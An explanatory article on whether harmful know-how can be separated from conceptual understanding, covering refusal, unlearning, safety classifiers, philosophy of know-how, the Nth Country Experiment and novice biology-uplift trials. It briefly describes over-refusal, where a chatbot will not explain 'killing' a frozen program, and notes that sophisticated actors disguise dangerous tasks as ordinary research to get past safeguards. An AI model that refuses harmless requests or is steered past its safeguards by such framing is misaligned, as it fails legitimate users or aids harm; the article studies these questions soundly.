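# Harmful know-how that cannot be separated from basic conceptual understanding

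## What do conceptual knowledge, know-how, refusal and unlearning mean?

Some dangerous skills depend on knowledge that is part of an ordinary education. Chemistry teachers, doctors and computer security staff need to understand things that a criminal could also use. This problem is older than computers, but it now also arises with language models, which are AI systems that learn from very large collections of text and answer questions on almost any subject. The companies that build these models have to decide which questions a model should refuse, and some researchers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model altogether. Both approaches require people to distinguish understanding something from being able to do it, which is sometimes hard.

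A student in a first computing course might ask a chatbot "What is phishing?", and so might someone who hopes to steal passwords. Both need the same answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, defines phishing, in essence, as fooling people with fake emails, messages or websites so that they give away passwords and other sensitive data. The student needs a definition like this to follow the rest of the course and recognise suspicious emails. The would-be thief learns from it that the trick exists and roughly what it involves. Nothing in the question shows which of them is asking, and rewording the answer does not help, since any sentence that explains phishing to the student also explains it to the thief. A finished message aimed at the staff of a particular company is different from a definition, and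 the hard cases lie somewhere between the two.

### Knowing what a thing is and knowing how to do it

Conceptual knowledge is knowing what a thing is, how it works in outline and how it relates to other things. Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme for classifying what students should learn, has a similar category. Iowa State University's *Revised Bloom's Taxonomy* separates factual knowledge, the basic elements of a subject, from conceptual knowledge, the "interrelationships among the basic elements within a larger structure". In baking, a person has factual knowledge if they know that yeast is alive, and conceptual knowledge if they know that yeast makes the loaf rise by feeding on sugars in the dough and giving off gas. The Iowa State version also has a heading for the techniques and methods of a subject, and for knowing when to use them. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Revising opinions about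 Bloom's taxonomy* traces the wording on conceptual knowledge to a 2002 paper by Krathwohl.

Definitional content is text that answers the question "what is X?", as an encyclopedia or introductory textbook does. It might say, for example, that bread is a food baked from flour and water, usually with yeast to raise it. Conceptual knowledge is a person's understanding, and a pupil can recite a definition without understanding the concept well. Operational instruction is information specific enough for a reader to follow as steps towards a result, such as a bread recipe with weights, oven temperature and baking time. Many sentences fall between definition and instruction. For example, "Leave the dough somewhere warm until it has doubled in size" explains what yeast does and is also a step in the recipe.

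Know-how is the ability to do something, whether or not the person can put it into words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives playing the piano and making a pie as examples, and uses a swimming lesson to show how know-how can come apart from knowing a truth. An instructor points at a swimmer and tells a beginner, correctly, "That is a way in which you could swim too". The beginner believes it, and so now has a true answer to the question "How could I swim?" Thrown into the pool, the beginner might still drown. (Philosophers disagree about whether know-how is nevertheless a special kind of knowledge of facts.)

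One thing the beginner lacks is tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and that written instructions leave out. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist, for example, can keep upright without being able to explain how, or even with an entirely wrong theory of balance. Polanyi also pointed to medicine, where a textbook's list of the symptoms of each disease is useless until the student has learnt to apply it at the bedside. Even when a teacher breaks a skill into parts and describes them, he argued, the teaching still relies on the pupil's own intelligent effort, and a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher was unable to say. So very detailed operational instructions can still fail to give a reader know-how.

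Dual-use means usable for both beneficial and harmful ends. Bengio and colleagues apply the term to research and technology that can serve fields such as healthcare or energy but can also be misused. Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, apply it to single concepts, and hold that whether a use is harmful depends on context, framing, intent and accompanying concepts. For example, knowing what makes a password easy to guess helps people choose a better password, but also helps them guess someone else's. The term applies to a kitchen knife as well as a branch of virology, so calling knowledge dual-use doesn't show how dangerous it is.

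Uplift comes closer to such a measure. It is how much more a person can do with a model's help than with the other sources available. Suppose that 100 novices try to mend a bicycle tyre with a search engine and 55 succeed, while 60 of another 100 succeed with both a search engine and a chatbot. The uplift is five percentage points. The same chatbot would seem far more useful if the comparison group had nothing to consult. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of experiment an uplift study. They use "marginal risk" for the related idea of the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

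### How a model learns

Here, saying that a language model "knows" something means that it can give correct answers about it or use it to solve a problem. The word implies nothing about whether the model has a mind.

Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text and other material. In pretraining, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples. A language model mostly practises predicting the next piece of a text, and when a prediction is wrong, a training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside its network. After weeks or months, this produces a base model, which has a broad stock of information but no settled way of answering questions. In post-training, developers shape how the model answers by training it further on selected examples and rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Most of the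 behaviour users notice, including the model's readiness to decline a request, comes from this stage. Finally, developers build the model into a larger system. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT adds a chat interface, web access and other components.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, stress that nobody can locate a single document in a model and delete it, as one could delete a record from a database. They distinguish observed information, which was in the training data, from latent information, which was not in the data but which the model can derive. If the model learns from one text that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday, and from another that Susan lives in Philadelphia, it may be able to conclude that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday.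 They also count "higher-order concepts", such as basketball, justice and mathematical reasoning, as a more complicated kind of latent information.

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between knowledge and capabilities. According to the paper, a piece of knowledge, such as a specific fact, typically has a fairly definite location in the model. A capability arises from many pieces of knowledge working together, sometimes from different fields, so it is spread more widely through the weights. This resembles the difference between a person knowing a fact and having a skill, but the comparison is only rough.

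### Where a developer can apply a restriction

A developer who wants to keep a model from giving out certain information can intervene in four places: the training data, the trained weights, the model's refusal behavior, and a classifier around the model.

Data filtering means removing text on a subject before training, so that the model never learns from it. After training, the developer has to either start again or change the model's weights. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has certain knowledge, or no longer shows it even if it still has it. Bogen and colleagues use "removal" for taking away the influence of particular training data and "suppression" for making certain outputs less likely, and they observe that researchers now call both of these unlearning. The standard for judging removal is a new model trained from scratch without the data, which is very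 expensive. Most unlearning methods for generative models aim at suppression.

A developer can also leave the knowledge in place and train the model to refuse. In post-training, the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests until declining becomes a habit. A refusal policy is the set of rules a model or its operator uses to decide what not to answer, and these rules vary between developers. The model's behavior does not always match the policy. It may answer a question that the policy rules out, or decline a harmless request, which is called over-refusal. For example, a chatbot over-refuses if it will not explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program because of the verb.

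The remaining place to apply a restriction is outside the model, with a safety classifier. This is a separate, smaller AI system that flags requests or answers that fall under the restriction. The operator can then block the answer or pass the request to a less capable model, an arrangement known as a fallback. The main model's weights don't change. The classifier needs some knowledge of its own, however. As Bogen and colleagues point out, a filter that stops pictures of Spiderman has to be able to recognise Spiderman, so a developer who has removed the character from the image model may still have to keep knowledge of him elsewhere in the system.

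Developers often use several of these measures together. The choice matters most when they publish the model's weights, because downloaded copies keep the effects of filtering the training data and altering the weights, but have a classifier only if the person running the copy sets one up.

### Forget sets and retain sets

Unlearning starts from two collections of examples. The forget set holds the examples a model should lose, and the retain set holds those it should keep. *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation* (2026) puts the usual aim in one line, as a sum that the training algorithm tries to make as small as possible:

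L_forget(D_f; θ) + L_retain(D_r; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, D_f for the forget set and D_r for the retain set. The forget term shrinks as the model does worse on the forget set, and the retain term shrinks as it does better on the retain set. Without the retain term, a model that had forgotten everything, including arithmetic and grammar, would count as a success.

The sum protects only what the retain set represents. Suppose the forget set contains the Harry Potter books and the retain set contains general knowledge. *Fantastic Beasts*, a set of stories in the same fictional world, is in neither. *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning* uses it as the example of harmless related material that a model may reject along with Harry Potter. Barez and colleagues' definition has a similar gap. It requires that performance on tasks unrelated to the forgotten material stay the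 same, but with dual-use knowledge, people worry about losing performance on related tasks. For this reason, Kale and Harris want each harmful use of a concept in the forget set to be matched with a benign use of the same concept in the retain set. For phishing, the forget set might include a fraudulent email, and the retain set a leaflet that teaches staff to spot one.

### Three senses of "inseparable"

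People who call harmful know-how inseparable from basic understanding may be talking about a text, about a human learner or about a model's weights.

Harmful know-how and conceptual knowledge are inseparable in a text when the same words convey both. For example, household safety advice warns people never to mix bleach with ammonia, because the mixture gives off a poisonous gas. The warning has to name both products, so removing one to keep the combination from a malicious reader would also remove the warning.

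Conceptual knowledge and know-how are inseparable in a learner when learning one brings the other. A bank clerk who learns which details make a fraudulent message look genuine also learns which details a fraudster would want to include. How much closer this brings someone to being able to write such a message varies from person to person. Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who has nearly everything needed for some harmful task from other sources and gets the missing piece from a single innocuous explanation. The same explanation would not bring most other readers any closer to being able to do the task.

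Harmful know-how and basic conceptual understanding are inseparable in a model's weights when the model stores or uses them in such a way that removing one damages the other. Researchers call such knowledge entangled. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the problem to shared representations, the internal patterns that harmful and harmless tasks both use. A change aimed at the harmful task alters those patterns and so worsens performance on the harmless one.

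A claim about separability can be true in one of these senses and false in another. Harry Potter and *Fantastic Beasts* are separable in a text and in a learner, because they are different works and a reader can know the first by heart without having opened the second. They may not be separable in a model's weights. A single sentence can both describe swimming and instruct someone in it, yet a beginner can understand the description and be no more able to swim than before.

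The senses also differ in what could change them. The wording of the bleach warning conveys both safety advice and harmful know-how, whoever reads it. What a learner gains depends on what they already know and can do. Entanglement in the weights depends on the model and the removal method, so a better method might reduce it. A failed attempt at unlearning is therefore no evidence about what a pupil could do with a textbook, and a trial with human novices cannot show whether a model would keep its other abilities if a chapter's content were removed.

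## When does explaining a concept already tell someone how to do it?

An explanation tells a reader how to do something when it supplies everything the reader was missing. For a few household dangers, that missing piece is a single fact, which ordinary safety advice contains. At the other extreme, a person can read an excellent encyclopedia article about heart transplants and be no closer to performing one.

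### Warnings that name the cause

The Washington State Department of Health's *Dangers of Mixing Bleach with Cleaners* opens with "Don't mix bleach with ammonia, acids, or other cleaners." Someone who wanted to hurt people could do what it warns against, so no rewording can keep the warning and remove the instruction.

A vaguer warning does not solve the problem. The CDC, the American public health agency, advises people never to mix bleach with "any other cleaners or disinfectants", according to KING 5, a Seattle television station. That wording does not name ammonia. A malicious reader learns slightly less but still knows what sort of thing to try, while a householder with a bottle labelled "ammonia" has to realise that it counts as a cleaner. A still vaguer warning, such as "take care with household chemicals", would tell the malicious reader almost nothing, but people would go on mixing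 bleach and ammonia by accident.

Those accidents also explain why the overlap is so complete. People can make this mistake while cleaning a bathroom, so it takes no special skill, and instructions would add little for someone who already knows the fact. Health departments may still be right to publish the warning, because a warning that contains a complete harmful instruction can prevent far more injuries than it helps anyone cause.

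### Definitions that come with an example

Textbooks usually follow a definition with an example, and in some subjects the example is more useful to a wrongdoer than the definition. When the instances of a concept are pieces of text, a textbook example is itself a real instance. Somebody could send the sample phishing email in a computing textbook, perhaps after changing the names.

Another case is SQL injection, an attack on databases. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to a database. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and GCVE's *CWE-89* reproduces its definition of this one. The weakness occurs when a program builds a database command partly from outside text and fails to neutralise the parts of that text that have a special meaning in SQL. The database can then treat the outside text as part of the command instead of as data.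 Programmers need to know this to write safe software. A reader could probably work out an example from the definition alone, but only if they already knew SQL well.

According to Lucideus' *An Introduction to CWE-89* (2018), one of the examples in MITRE's entry describes how attackers in 2008 compromised a large number of web servers with a single piece of text that worked against many different programs. Anyone with a copy of that text would have had most of an attack. A sample phishing email is less complete, since the sender usually has to adapt it to its recipients.

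Unlike the bleach warning, these explanations still make sense without the part that is easiest to misuse. An author can print the definition without an example, describe an example in general terms, or choose one that works only on practice software. A student who sees no examples can still understand what phishing is, but learns less about spotting it, because people learn to recognise suspicious messages partly by looking at several. A good lesson in spotting phishing is therefore hard to separate from the harmful use.

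### When a good end and a bad end share a step

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post by the AI developer Anthropic announcing a narrower safety classifier for one of its models, gives two medical examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone with a harmful aim might want to take either step. Anthropic adds that sophisticated actors know how to exploit this ambiguity by making dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

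Here two activities overlap, and a text contributes to both only if it is detailed enough to guide them. A school biology book might define a live vaccine as one that contains a weakened but living form of a pathogen. A pupil can infer that somebody grew the pathogen, but doesn't learn how. But a person could follow a laboratory manual's instructions for the shared step whatever they meant to do next. Readers of the story of captopril learn that some snake venom lowers blood pressure and that this led to a medicine, but they don't learn how to isolate anything.

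The two examples are therefore good evidence that it is hard to tell the purpose of a request for detailed laboratory help, but they do little to show that explaining what a vaccine is gives anyone a weapon. Anthropic does not argue that it does, and one aim of the change to the classifier was to let through more questions from people learning biology.

### What most definitions leave out

In a heart transplant, surgeons replace a patient's failing heart with a healthy one from a donor. That definition is adequate, but it leaves out almost everything surgeons need to perform the operation. They need materials, beginning with a heart that suits the patient. They need to know quantities, such as drug doses, and the conditions in which the organ will survive transport. They have to notice and correct problems. They also need years of practice, because much of their skill is tacit.

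People can understand many harmful concepts without knowing how to put them into practice. Everyone who has heard of counterfeiting knows that it means making imitation money and passing it off as real, but hardly anyone could produce a convincing banknote. A definition has to distinguish counterfeiting from printing toy money or stealing real notes, so it needs to mention the result and the deception, but not the process. The bleach warning is unusual because the harmful process is so short that naming it describes it in full.

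Whether an explanation tells someone how to do something depends on the reader's existing skill as well as the explanation's length. A surgical textbook contains much more detail than a one-sentence definition, but it still wouldn't enable someone who has never held a scalpel to operate. A few pages of it may be enough for a trained surgeon who wants to learn one new technique.

### Ryle on knowing facts and knowing how

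Philosophers have argued for decades about whether any amount of description could give someone know-how. Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, held that it could not. His example is a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but still plays stupidly, because he doesn't see which maxim suits the position on the board or how to apply it.

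Ryle argued that explaining the opponent's failure by a missing truth about when to use each maxim leads to an infinite regress. Suppose a pupil accepts that all cats are mammals and that Tom is a cat, but does not see that Tom must be a mammal. The teacher adds that if the first two statements are true, then Tom is a mammal. The pupil agrees, but still fails to draw the conclusion. The teacher could go on adding truths forever. The pupil lacks the ability to infer one truth from others, and Ryle concluded that this ability is not itself a further truth.

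On Ryle's view, an explanation never gives someone know-how by itself, because a text can only impart truths, and people learn a method through exercises, criticism and example. He still thought that recipes and maxims, which he said belonged to "manuals for novices", helped people who were half-trained. Experts did not need them, and there had to be experts before anybody could write the manual.

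Ryle's distinction can accommodate the bleach warning, even though the warning looks like a counterexample. An adult who reads it already knows how to open a bottle and pour, and lacks only the fact it states, so one sentence is enough. Ryle's argument shows that facts cannot replace a missing skill, but it does not show that a given reader lacks the skill.

Ryle also distinguished "museum-possession" of knowledge from "workshop-possession". He thought that someone who could recite the distance from Oxford to Henley from a list, but couldn't use it to work out any other distance on the map, did not effectively possess the knowledge. If that is right, a teacher who wants pupils to understand a subject, and not just repeat it, wants them to be able to use what they learn, including in ways that may be harmful.

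The main reply to Ryle is that people can apply a truth without any further intelligent act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Carl Ginet, in which someone leaving a room acts on the knowledge that turning the knob and pushing the door will open it, without stopping to consider that fact. If knowledge can guide action automatically, Ryle's regress never starts. Defenders of Ryle answer that applying the right maxim can be intelligent or stupid even when it isn't deliberate, so some skill in applying truths still needs explaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* also warns that the recent debate has misappropriated Ryle's work, so answering the regress does not address everything he held.

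### Stanley and Williamson on know-how as knowledge of facts

In 2001 the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true. Part of their argument is grammatical. Knowing where to find an Italian newspaper means knowing a true answer to the question "Where could I find one?", and knowing what to do in an emergency also means knowing an answer. By the same reasoning, knowing how to make pasta means knowing that a particular method is one you could use to make it. A cook needs to know only one such method, not every recipe.

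If know-how consists of facts, then a book could in principle convey it, and the boundary between explanation and instruction would depend on which facts the author included. Ordinary life offers some support for this, since people learn to change a light bulb by reading how to do it, without a teacher.

A beginner may know a true answer to "How could I swim?" and still drown, which is the obvious objection to Stanley and Williamson's view. They respond that the beginner knows the right fact in the wrong way. To know how to swim, a person has to grasp the way of swimming under a "practical mode of presentation", which differs from seeing someone do it or hearing about it. Critics find this obscure, and some suspect that the term is just another name for know-how. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, went further, arguing that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their proposal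 seriously.

The philosopher Carlotta Pavese tries to clarify the idea by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations the machine can already carry out and specifies how to combine them. On Pavese's account, a person who thinks of a task practically has broken it into parts they can perform. A recipe that includes the step "fold in the egg whites" is therefore complete only for a cook who already knows how to fold them in.

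Stanley and Williamson's view that know-how is knowledge of a fact in a practical form does not imply that telling someone the fact will pass on the know-how. Mark can teach John that Turin is in northern Italy by telling him, but telling John how to swim will not make him able to swim. People who think that know-how is factual knowledge can accept this, because telling does not fully convey some other factual knowledge either. For example, someone who has only heard about a murder does not know about it in the same way as someone who saw it. So the two sides can agree that being told how to swim does not make a beginner able to swim, even though they disagree about what know-how is.

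The encyclopedia also gives an opposite example. Swimming motions are a way of escaping from an avalanche. A swimmer from the tropics can make these motions well, but he doesn't know how to escape from an avalanche because he has no conception of snow or avalanches. The philosophers John Bengson and Marc Moffett use the case to argue that know-how requires a correct conception of what one is doing as well as familiarity with a way of doing it. The case also shows how an explanation can complete a skill. If the swimmer learns what an avalanche is and that swimming motions help, he may have most of what he needs. The householder who reads about bleach is in much the same position.

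### Bridgman on concepts as operations

Under a different theory, explaining any concept would also mean giving instructions. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, the physicist Percy Bridgman (1927) wrote that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". He had been shaken by Einstein's discovery that physicists had been using ideas such as simultaneity without asking how anyone would check them. His main example was length. To find the length of a house, a person lays a measuring rod along it, marks where the rod ends, moves the rod to the mark, and counts how many times this is repeated. According to Bridgman, the concept of length involves nothing more than this procedure.

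In Bridgman's theory, a concept means the operations used to measure or test for it, so explaining any concept would tell someone how to do something. But even if taking a patient's temperature were the whole meaning of "fever", someone who learned the concept would be able to detect a fever, not cause one. The theory would therefore tie a harmful concept to a harmful ability only where testing for a thing and producing it are the same act. A programmer who checks for SQL injection by attempting it on their own website comes close to this.

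Philosophers have mostly rejected operationalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) sets out two main objections. The first is that there is more to a concept's meaning than operations. If "temperature" meant only a particular thermometer reading, nobody could sensibly ask whether the thermometer was accurate. The second is that scientists use valuable concepts that have no direct measuring procedure. Bridgman acknowledged some of these, including the stresses inside a solid body, and asked only that a theory connect with physical operations somewhere. In 1938 he conceded that his statement about synonymous operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context".

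In his discussion of length, Bridgman also observed that a full description of the precautions needed to measure a house "would fill a large treatise". The rod has to be at the right temperature, for example, and must not be a magnet. In principle, the description would also have to specify how fast and along what path a person moves the rod from one mark to the next. People leave such details out because experience has shown that they make no difference to the result. A short description is thus enough for a task that tolerates careless handling. When small variations ruin the result, a reader who has only the short description will probably fail, and may not know why.

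### Bostrom's idea hazards and data hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a vocabulary that seems closer to what a censor or an AI developer would need. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He divides these hazards partly by the form of the information. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without a detailed specification.

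In some of the examples above, this distinction works well as the line between definition and instruction, with ideas permitted and data withheld. MITRE's outline of SQL injection is a general idea, while the text that attackers used in 2008 is specific data. Similarly, the fact that live vaccines contain living pathogens is an idea, and a laboratory's working instructions are data.

The amount of detail in a text is only a rough guide to how much it helps someone do what it describes. The bleach warning would count as an idea because it gives no quantities or specifications, yet a reader needs hardly any more detail to act on it. Most readers could do nothing with the surgical textbook, even though it is full of data.

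Bostrom writes that a general idea "may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer requires". His example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb. That idea might have been enough for a government with many physicists to begin a weapons programme, but schoolchildren now learn it in history lessons and pose no danger. Bostrom adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible can help others to repeat it, even without any explanation.

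Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, in which drawing attention to an idea raises the risk even though the idea is already public. An adversary has many possible ways to do harm and may not know which to pursue. By this reasoning, a prominent public warning carries some risk however carefully it is worded, and so does a conspicuous attempt at suppression. He mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

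The distinction between ideas and data is a reasonable way to begin sorting texts, but a poor rule for deciding which ones to withhold. Bostrom offered it as part of a catalogue of the ways information can do harm, not as a rule for withholding texts. He expressly left aside how common or serious those harms are and how they compare with the benefits.

### What places a concept near one end or the other

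How close an explanation comes to an instruction depends mostly on the work that remains once a person understands the concept. It comes close if the remaining steps are ordinary actions with household items, and is much further away if the reader would still need rare materials, a laboratory or manual training. Any assessment also has to specify the reader, because a definition of SQL injection leaves a database programmer with far less to do than someone who has never programmed.

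Whether an explanation is enough also depends on how much error the task tolerates. People can get some tasks right by accident, so a rough description is enough. Other tasks fail unless every condition is correct, and a person working from a definition can't tell which condition was wrong. Success at these tasks depends mostly on details that an encyclopedia leaves out.

Whether an explanation has to include the method also depends on why the innocent reader needs it. Someone who wants to avoid an accident has to know its cause, so a useful warning describes the harmful act. To follow a news report about counterfeiting, a reader only needs to know what counterfeiters produce and why it is a crime, so an author can leave out the process. Concepts whose instances are pieces of text fall between these cases, because an author can define them fairly safely, but an example may itself be usable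 for harm.

How close explaining a concept comes to telling someone how to use it can also change while the concept's definition stays the same. A bread machine kneads the dough and controls the heat, so its owner needs to know much less about baking than a person with a bowl and an oven. Ready-made tools for attacking databases would similarly reduce how much someone needs to know to carry out SQL injection. Programmers can make an explanation less useful to an attacker by fixing weaknesses. Text that broke into a website in 2008 is useless against that site once they have fixed the weakness it exploited.

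## Does understanding a concept bring a person close to carrying it out?

A person who understands a concept is usually still far from being able to carry it out if the work needs a laboratory or a workshop. The evidence comes from the history of nuclear weapons and recent experiments in which novices attempted laboratory biology. The participants had a research library or the internet, so the results mostly show how far people get with much more information than a definition. None of these studies compares people who understand a concept with people who don't.

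### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, asked two young physicists to design a nuclear weapon from published sources alone. They were standing in for the "Nth country", meaning whichever state might get the bomb next. According to the National Security Archive (2025), the physicists had recent doctorates but no experience of weapons work. They could use the laboratory's computers, but could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that the members' facial expressions would not give them hints. A third physicist joined in 1965, and one of the first two left the following year. After three person-years of work they had a final design, which they believed was credible without a test.

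People still disagree about whether the design would have worked. David Dobson, one of the physicists, recalled that James Frank, a senior colleague, told them the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, found no public evidence of success. Officials have blacked out most of the laboratory's technical critique, but according to a surviving passage, confidence in the predicted yield was unwarranted. The National Security Archive has since published a briefing in which Frank told officials that the experiment had succeeded, but the details that would support this are still secret.

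Even a complete success would show only that highly trained people could turn published research into a design on paper. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Nobody built the weapon, and the laboratory estimated that producing the material for it would take a large industrial plant and several hundred staff.

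The experiment partly supports Bostrom's point that knowing something is possible helps people to repeat it. The physicists listed "knowing that a bomb could be built" among their advantages over the scientists of the Second World War. But by 1964 every newspaper reader knew that too. The physicists also had their training, three years to work, and a large scientific literature published since 1945.

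### Can a skill disappear while the textbooks survive?

Frank doubted that documents were enough to pass on the ability to make a bomb. He told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but most technical people felt that "the transfer of knowledge and understanding is much more difficult".

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that weapons design depends partly on tacit knowledge, which exists only in the people who have it. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, much of the skill would be lost even though the physics textbooks remained, and later designers would have to reinvent part of it.

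MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* describes what happened when other countries tried to copy the first American design. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave them top priority, yet the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. They also interviewed American weapons designers, who insisted that their enormous computer programs had not removed the need for human judgement.

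The Soviet delay can't be attributed to a lack of tacit knowledge alone, because the country also had to produce plutonium after a devastating war. Britain also took longer than the original project, even though several British scientists had worked on the American bomb and presumably brought some tacit knowledge home. Materials and industry must explain part of both delays. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that people willing to take short cuts might make a crude device fairly quickly.

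Their argument is compatible with the Nth Country Experiment, which tested design on paper and left out manufacture. If they are right, people can keep a concept for generations after losing the ability to carry it out. That is more plausible for a skill that took thousands of specialists to develop than for one a person can learn in an afternoon.

### Brent and McKelvey's case against relying on tacit knowledge

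Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". A patient expert could write down know-how that nobody has recorded yet, and a language model might then pass it on, but every learner will need practice to acquire know-how that cannot be written down.

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND Corporation, 2025) that safety assessments may create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier to biological weapons. The data scientist Stephen Turner explains in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) that their main step is to break tacit knowledge into separate capabilities that somebody could describe in words. For example, a baker's feel for when dough is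 ready might become "press it with a finger and watch how quickly the dent fills".

Brent and McKelvey offer two kinds of evidence. The first is the case of Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist, who had no scientific training but learnt enough from online sources to make a bomb. The second is a set of conversations with three AI models from 2024, which they judged to have given accurate guidance on a laboratory task involving a virus.

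The Breivik case supports only part of their conclusion. According to Turner, following written instructions was not enough for Breivik, who also had to choose between alternatives and repeatedly work out what had gone wrong. He seems to have gained tacit knowledge by practising alone, so a determined person may be able to do without a teacher. But the case does not show that a text can replace practice, or how many others tried and gave up.

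The conversations with AI models show what the models could write, but nobody followed the advice in a laboratory. Turner stresses this gap because even a good description of a procedure leaves out many small decisions that people make at the bench.

Part of the dispute comes from using "tacit knowledge" to mean two things. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) uses the term for both skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognising a subtle visual cue, and "received wisdom", such as steps that laboratories use but leave out of the written procedure. Brent and McKelvey's argument is much stronger for received wisdom, since people in a laboratory already pass it on by talking.

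### Tests on a computer

The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) is meant to measure practical knowledge of this kind. Its questions are about how to solve problems that arise in virology experiments, and a person or model has to pick out all the correct statements from a list. According to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities.

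That result is good evidence for Brent and McKelvey's claim that much practical knowledge can be written down, but weaker evidence about what a novice could do with the model. An expert wrote each question, so somebody had already noticed the problem and described it in the right terms. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter, or even that it has failed.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices in silico (computer-based) biology problems from eight collections, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and compared those who had language models with those who had only the internet. Ten people without a science background did the written problems, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, did longer coding tasks, mostly one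 each. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four collections for which expert scores existed.

This is a large uplift, but it does not show that the novices came to understand more biology. Models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so many novices would have scored higher by copying the model's answer. The sample was also small, especially for the written problems.

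### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such help carries over to physical work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

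The participants attempted five tasks that together imitated the stages of making a virus in a laboratory. The organisers told them what to achieve but gave them no procedures or definitions, and trained them only in laboratory safety. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

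The low totals matter more than the difference between the groups for judging what a concept contributes. About 94% of participants did not finish, even though all of them could read encyclopedias, textbooks and scientific papers, watch videos of people doing similar work, and try as often as they liked in a fully equipped laboratory. In the internet group, scores on a nonverbal reasoning test predicted success at growing cells, but earlier biology experience did not. This is weak evidence, because almost everyone was a beginner and experience is only a rough guide to understanding.

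The trial also counts against treating tacit knowledge as a dependable barrier. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be hard because people traditionally learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor, but 55% of the internet group succeeded without one. In a 2024 Anthropic pilot, all eight participants also did surprisingly well at basic laboratory tasks. Far fewer people than expected succeeded at assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty lay in choosing the right materials, which depends more on information than on manual skill.

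The AI models seem to have helped a little. Among participants who had them, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those who didn't, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among those who attended regularly, the difference was significant, at 79.7% and 62.5%. The group with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, they found that a larger share of the group with models had completed the step in 21 cases. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that a novice with a model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

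So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect on the main measure. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other features of the trial also limit what it can show about real dangers. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made their task easier than the real one. But they had only four hours of training in how to use the models, and more practised users might have got more out of them.

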